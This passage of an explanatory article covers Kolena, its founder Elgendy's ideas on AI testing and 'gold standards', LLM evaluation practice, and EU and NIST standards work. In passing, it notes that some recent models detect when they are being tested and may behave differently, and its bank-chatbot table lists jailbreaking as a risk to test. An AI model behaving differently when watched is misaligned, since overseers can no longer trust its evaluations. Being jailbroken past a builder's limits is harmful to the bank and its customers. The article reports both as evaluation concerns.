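Testing hundreds of scenarios makes false alarms more common. Suppose a new model is no better or worse than the old one in any of 200 scenarios. It will still get different images wrong, so some scores will drop by chance. If the team flags only drops so large that chance alone would produce them in 5% of scenarios, it should expect about 10 false alarms. If it blocks a release whenever any score drops, it will rarely release a model.

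One of Yan's readers says that strict limits produce meaningless failures that engineers learn to ignore, while tests with loose limits hardly check anything. The reader sees no good balance between the two, but that is too pessimistic. A team can retest flagged cases on fresh images, and only about one false alarm in 20 should be flagged again. It can also let only a few critical cases block a release, as Elgendy suggests, and use large test sets for those. Both methods require more data, which his figures for labour saved don't appear to count.

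### Language models

Software that uses a language model needs the same kind of testing. In *CASPER*, Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026) argue that engineers should test such software by slice, as Elgendy recommends, because one failed example gives too little information and a total score is too coarse. They built a tool that forms slices automatically and predicts which ones a change has damaged. On software that repairs bugs in code, the tool found the damaged slices sooner than random-order checking did. But they call automatic slicing an open research problem, so Elgendy's customers will still have to choose many of their scenarios by hand.

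Companies now run these tests much as he recommended. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a fixed set of tests, built from core tasks and past failures, to rerun whenever the model, the prompt or the underlying documents change substantially. Since a language model can phrase a correct answer in many ways, the tests check for new factual errors or leaks of sensitive data rather than identical text.

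In an example from Anthropic's training material for its programming assistant, Claude Code, someone shortens the assistant's instructions and deletes a line about what it may write to a log. The assistant then writes code that records a customer's name and phone number, one of five checks fails, and the system blocks the change. After each failure in use, the team adds a permanent test.

Anthropic's guide to evals suggests starting with 20 to 50 tasks taken from real failures, slightly more than Elgendy's customers start with. That many is enough early on, when each change has a large effect, but a mature product needs more. Tests of abilities the product already has should pass nearly every time. Engineers should also run each task more than once, because a model that succeeds 75% of the time will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time.

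Tests can be wrong. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on a benchmark called CORE-Bench, partly because the grading rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…". After researchers fixed such faults and gave the model a less restrictive setup, it scored 95%. A team that trusted the first score would have improved the wrong thing. Some recent models also detect when they are being tested, so they may behave differently in use.

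Anthropic's experience shows how much a good test suite can still miss, and it is a strong argument for testing the whole product. In early 2026, users complained for about two months that Claude Code had got worse. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, explains that the cause was three separate problems in the software around the models, not the models themselves. One was a bug that kept deleting the assistant's earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for an hour.

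But Anthropic already had evals, and they caught none of the three. According to InfoQ (2026), the suite was too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality from changes to the prompt, the deletion bug appeared only in old sessions, and staff were using different versions from the public. Anthropic now plans to run broader tests for every change to the main prompt, have more staff use the public version, and release changes gradually.

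## Quality standards, AI agents and Kolena's change of product

By 2024, Elgendy saw testing as only a step towards what Kolena's customers needed. He told MLOps Community that he began to think this in a product design meeting, when his co-founder Andrew Shi said that Kolena gave customers testing but not quality. Customers could find out exactly where their models failed, but Elgendy felt that something was still missing.

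Elgendy explains quality with an example from manufacturing. A $1 pen can pass its quality check while a $100 pen fails, because each has its own specification. Nobody expects the $1 pen to last for years or write in severe weather. Similarly, a chatbot for gamers on Twitch needs less precision than a bank's, which cannot tell a customer that a price will be "three-ish". The specification can also include speed. A model running on a device in the field might have to answer within half a second, while one in a data centre could take a couple of seconds.

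Elgendy's definition requires a product to perform as intended, safely, and with no risks unknown to its makers. No team can test directly for a risk it hasn't thought of, as Synapse found with its knives. The definition works better as a reason for companies to pool what they know about risks, which is roughly what he later proposed.

### What a gold standard contains

Elgendy's name for these shared requirements is "gold standards". Each would have four parts:

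- a list of what the product has to do and the risks it carries
- a method for testing each item on the list
- a metric for each test
- an acceptable score.

Elgendy would sort the standards by industry and then by application. A developer would open the section on generative AI, choose the financial sector, and then choose customer support or financial advice. He would stop at that level, because a separate standard for every product would be too much work, and leave each team to define its own test cases. *AI governance and quality assurance* (2025), by the law firm Linklaters, similarly advises companies to fit their quality checks to the context and industry in which they use a tool.

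Elgendy wants model cards, the short documents in which developers report how a model performs, to follow the same four headings. He sees these cards as an attempt to fill the same gap, but thinks they don't give buyers enough reason to trust them. The data and methods are often unclear, and each company decides which risks to report. CHAI, a health-sector coalition, has tried a shared format by presenting a model card that it endorses. A common format makes omissions easier to spot, though a developer can still choose test data that makes the model look better than it is.

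### The bank's support bot

Elgendy's fullest example is a bank's customer-support chatbot. He never writes out a complete standard for it, but his remarks cover much of one.

| Item | What Elgendy says about it | What the standard would still have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Acceptable accuracy runs from 70% to 90%, depending on the product | The figure for banks, and the questions to ask |
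| Response time | Five to seven seconds may be fine if the screen shows a spinner | How often the bot may take longer |
| Financial advice | The law may forbid it, or the bot may need to add a caveat | What counts as advice |
| Hallucination | The bot may confidently give a wrong answer when the bank's documents contain none | How often this may happen |
| Jailbreaking | A user may get the bot past the limits its builders set | Which attacks to try, and how many times |
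| Personal data | Leaks need their own test method | What data the bot may reveal, and to whom |

Elgendy calls jailbreaking a type of hallucination. Most engineers distinguish the two, because a jailbroken bot may reveal true information that it was supposed to withhold.

To test the rule on financial advice, a team might write 500 prompts that ask for advice, some directly and some indirectly. It would also need ordinary questions, such as the interest rate on a savings account, to check whether the bot refuses too much. Even if the bot gives advice on none of the 500, its true failure rate could be as high as 0.6%, by the rough rule that the upper 95% limit after zero failures in *n* independent trials is 3/*n*. At that rate, a bank with 10,000 similar requests a day would see about 60 failures a day.

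The acceptable scores are the hardest part to fill in. Accuracy of 90% might do for questions about branch opening hours, but a bot that protected customers' account details only 90% of the time would be unusable. Each row of the table needs its own limit, and lawyers or regulators should set several of them. The list also has to keep up with the law. Clancy (2026) reports in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks have more time to meet Europe's rules for high-risk systems, but that from August 2026 they must disclose their use of chatbots to customers. Elgendy's remarks from 2024 don't mention disclosure.

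### A nine-month plan

Elgendy said no single company could write these standards. He wanted the companies that build AI, the regulators and the makers of tools to write them together. The toolmakers, including Kolena, would automate the checks so that the rules didn't slow builders down. He thought this could end a stand-off in which regulators wanted rules and builders resisted them. This arrangement would also have made products like Kolena's part of how companies complied.

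The AI Quality Conference in San Francisco on 25 June 2024 was to launch the work. Kolena and MLOps Community's *AIQCON*, the announcement, invited people to help create "the gold standard of AI Quality". Working groups, open to anyone, would then follow a nine-month programme:

1. In the first three months they would study the chosen domains. Elgendy named robotics (including self-driving vehicles), e-commerce and finance, the last two because he saw the highest adoption of generative AI there.
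2. In the next three they would define the risks, specifications and acceptable scores, and provide a portal where a developer could look up a domain.
3. In the last three they would work out the processes and tools, so that a company could hand the result to its engineers.

That schedule would have ended in March 2025.

Elgendy had announced a government panel with people from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Defense and the White House. The event page, MLOps Community's *AI Quality Conference*, lists about 70 speakers, but none from those three institutions. The only public official listed is Scott Wiener, a California state senator. Most of the others built AI products, sold tools or invested in companies that did. Regulators, one corner of Elgendy's triangle, seem to have been poorly represented, though officials may have come without being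 listed.

The organisers published the talks. MLOps Community's *AIQCON SAN FRANCISCO 2024* (2024) collects recordings posted in July and August, including one by Gordon Hart on how to establish gold standards. There is no public trace of a finished standard, a working-group paper or the portal. The groups may have met and written private drafts, but the plan was for something any company could use, and that doesn't seem to have appeared.

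Before the event, Brinkmann had raised an objection on the podcast, citing a comic in which people unhappy with 13 competing standards write one to replace them all and end up with 14. Elgendy replied that the four-part layout would be useful even if groups disagreed about what to put in it, because they would at least be "talking the same language" and could argue about metrics and acceptable ranges.

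This answers only part of the objection. Two banks could use the same four headings but different questions and pass marks, and a customer still couldn't compare their bots. There was also earlier work for Elgendy to build on, since ISO (2024), the international standards organisation, had released a technical specification on evaluating the quality of AI systems in January, five months before the conference.

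Others have since proposed much the same thing. *AI Standards for Global Impact*, from the United Nations telecommunications agency (ITU), includes a call for a "quality index" for specific uses, to help people decide when an AI product is good enough to release. *AI Solutions Quality Index (ASQI)* (Hallensleben, 2025) proposes a similar index to help companies choose what to buy. Sebastian Hallensleben chairs the European committee on AI standards but also works for Resaro, a company that tests AI, so some of the support for the idea outside Kolena comes from another vendor.

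### Testing before release

In his letter after Kolena's 2023 funding round, Elgendy argued that regulators had ways to monitor AI products in use but lacked good ways to test them beforehand. He asked readers to imagine the US drug regulator abolishing clinical trials and just monitoring patients who took new medicines.

The comparison is persuasive for a weapon detector, where the first sign of a fault could be a gun on an aeroplane. It is less useful for deciding how much testing is enough, because a company may change an AI product every week, whereas a drug's formula stays the same after approval. Users also do things that testers never thought of. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2025), Hylak cites OpenAI's own review of a fault in a model's behaviour as evidence that real use exposes problems evaluations miss, and he recommends monitoring in addition to testing. Elgendy would probably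 agree, since he calls monitoring helpful in his letter and Kolena's testing platform included it.

By 2026, public bodies had made some progress on testing before release. NIST (2026) launched a voluntary programme in July that tests models on data their developers have never seen. NIST's *AITE Overview* describes the first three tasks, all of which involve reading images:

| Task | Trials | Metric |
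|---|---|---|
| Controlling quantum dots, tiny devices that hold single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Checking variants in the human genome | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Recognising public safety events | 3,000 | Detection cost function |

NIST plans to publish every result with the name of the organisation that submitted the model, though so far it lists only an example model. The programme provides a neutral tester and a known method, both of which Elgendy found missing from model cards. But each task has a single overall metric and the overview gives no pass mark, so a hospital or police force would still have to decide what score is good enough.

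Europe has gone further in law but more slowly than planned. The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to produce standards supporting the AI Act by April 2025, according to a timeline from the Council of the EU. The deadline later moved to August 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure that lets a draft skip the final vote if it does well in public consultation.

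The first standard to support the Act, EN 18286, followed in July 2026, more than three years after the request. It sets requirements for a company's quality management system. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) notes that the standard isn't specific to any sector. A bank that followed it would still have to decide how often its support bot may be wrong. According to Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, the same committee has published 18 documents and has 35 more in development.

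After a standard is published, the Commission checks it against the Act, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. If the Commission approves the standard and lists it in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it are presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. The Act is not expected to take full effect until 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated in October 2026). The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) records a request for more openness about how the standards bodies work. Nine months for three industries looks very optimistic compared with this process, although a voluntary standard needs less agreement than one with legal force.

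The work of MLCommons, an industry consortium, may be the closest match to Elgendy's idea. MLCommons contributes to ISO's 42119 series on AI testing, which sets broad guidelines. It also publishes its own AILuminate benchmarks, which turn such guidelines into tests of generative AI's safety and security. Those benchmarks cover generative AI in general, so an industry's own requirements would have to be added.

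### Three forecasts

Around this time, Elgendy told Cerebral Valley that evaluating language models was "a short-term play", because the companies that make the models would fix the problem themselves. He admitted that this prediction might be controversial.

It hasn't happened so far. Companies still sell evaluation tools in 2026, and the model makers don't do all the testing of their own models. Two outside evaluators, METR and Apollo Research, have tested models from both OpenAI and Anthropic.

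Those outside tests are weaker evidence against Elgendy's forecast than they look, because they cover the developers' own models, while he was talking about tools for companies that build products on language models. For those companies, his own account of quality is the better argument against the forecast. A model maker can reduce hallucinations for everybody, but it doesn't know which questions a particular bank's lawyers want the bot to refuse, so somebody at the bank has to test that.

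His second prediction, that evaluating agents would be the next frontier, has held up well. An agent is a program that uses a model to take actions, such as blocking suspicious network traffic, as well as to answer questions. *Ship reliable AI faster*, a session from the monitoring-software company Datadog, teaches teams to trace each step an agent takes and to catch losses of quality before users notice. *What Is AI Product Quality?*, from another vendor, Arize, explains why scoring single steps isn't enough. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a 20-step task without error only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), if the steps are independent. But most of today's agents run on language models, so the growth of agent testing is also evidence against the idea that language-model evaluation would fade.

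The third prediction was that "RAG is going away", as he put it in his later interview with Cerebral Valley. Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, lets a language model answer from documents it wasn't trained on. In its usual form, the software:

1. cuts the documents into passages and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning
2. turns the user's question into a vector as well
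3. finds the passages whose vectors are closest to it
4. gives those passages to the model along with the question, and the model writes an answer from them.

Elgendy complained that RAG has too many components to tune and maintain and struggles with large amounts of data. One possible replacement is to give the model whole documents at once. Amr Awadallah compared the two methods in a talk at Elgendy's conference and mentioned a model that can take in a million tokens (words or parts of words). According to his abstract, each method is better in some situations.

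Elgendy's replacement for RAG was a Kolena product called Restructured. When a user asks a question, it searches the documents with vectors, picks out the most relevant pieces and uses a language model to produce the answer, which is RAG by the ordinary definition. SiliconANGLE's *Kolena’s new AI agents enhance unstructured data quality to make LLMs smarter* (2024) reports the company's view that RAG is "outdated" and, in the next sentence, that Restructured combines RAG with other methods. Elgendy may have been right that better versions of RAG would replace simple ones, but his own product still used the technique.

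### From testing tools to leases

With Restructured, Kolena also started a different business. It presented the product in a webinar, *Restructured* (2024), on 24 September 2024, three months after the conference, and formally launched it in November. Elgendy says Kolena did this because developers and business leaders at the conference kept asking him to extend its data-quality tools to staff who don't write software. He said 80% of companies' data was in documents, slides and emails, and that extracting anything useful from it took many people.

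Law firms were among the first customers, and Kolena's *AI for Legal* advertises help with reviewing contracts. Elgendy told Cerebral Valley that one top-tier firm had cut its case discovery time by over 60%. SiliconANGLE reported that a top-tier firm sped up the same work by up to 80%. Neither account names the firm, and the figures may refer to different firms or measures. Andy Thurai, an outside analyst, told SiliconANGLE that the search technology sounded compelling but wondered whether it could succeed as a standalone product.

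By 2026 the company had narrowed its focus to documents for property companies, insurers and banks, and its published product list had no tool for testing models. The products' main uses include lease abstraction, which means pulling the important terms out of a long lease, and analysing loss runs, an insurance customer's history of claims. Kolena's "about" page now explains its founding as a response to the "chaos of documents" and does not mention airports or missed guns. Of the eleven articles under Elgendy's name on Kolena's website, ten are about such documents, and the other is his letter about testing.

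The reported savings are still large and still come from customers Kolena chose to feature. In Kolena's *The Pragmatic AI Podcast*, an insurance firm says it cut a four-hour analysis to five minutes. On the same page, a property company's lawyer credits Kolena with saving about four hours on each of 58 leases, worth nearly $100,000. That works out to about 232 hours at roughly $430 an hour, which is believable for an outside law firm but high for a company's own staff.

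Kolena moved away from its testing tool gradually. The software library that connects customers' programs to the testing platform reached version 1.41.0 on 22 October 2024, according to piwheels' *kolena-client* page. PyPI, the main public store of Python software, lists 28 later releases. Kolena uploaded the newest with a version of Python that came out in August 2025, so it was still maintaining the library then.

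Kolena may have changed its product because few companies would pay for testing, or because it saw a better market. It has published no sales figures for either business. Datadog and Arize still sell evaluation tools, which suggests that customers exist, but general-purpose tools may be hard to sell. hamel.dev's *A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products* argues that the best investment for an AI team is a simple viewer built for its own data, because off-the-shelf tools rarely suit a particular field. A team that takes this advice may test carefully without buying anything from a company like Kolena.

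Accuracy is also among the top concerns of Kolena's new customers in property, according to *What real estate professionals are really looking for in AI* (2025), the company's analysis of 654 sales conversations. Kolena also publishes a guide for buyers of document software that recommends checking precision, recall and hallucination rates. But these firms want software that reads a lease correctly, and may expect the seller to do the testing. Demand for independent checks is harder to judge. Resaro's *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance* (2026), produced with the nonprofit Partnership on AI, still treats the source of lasting demand as an open question.
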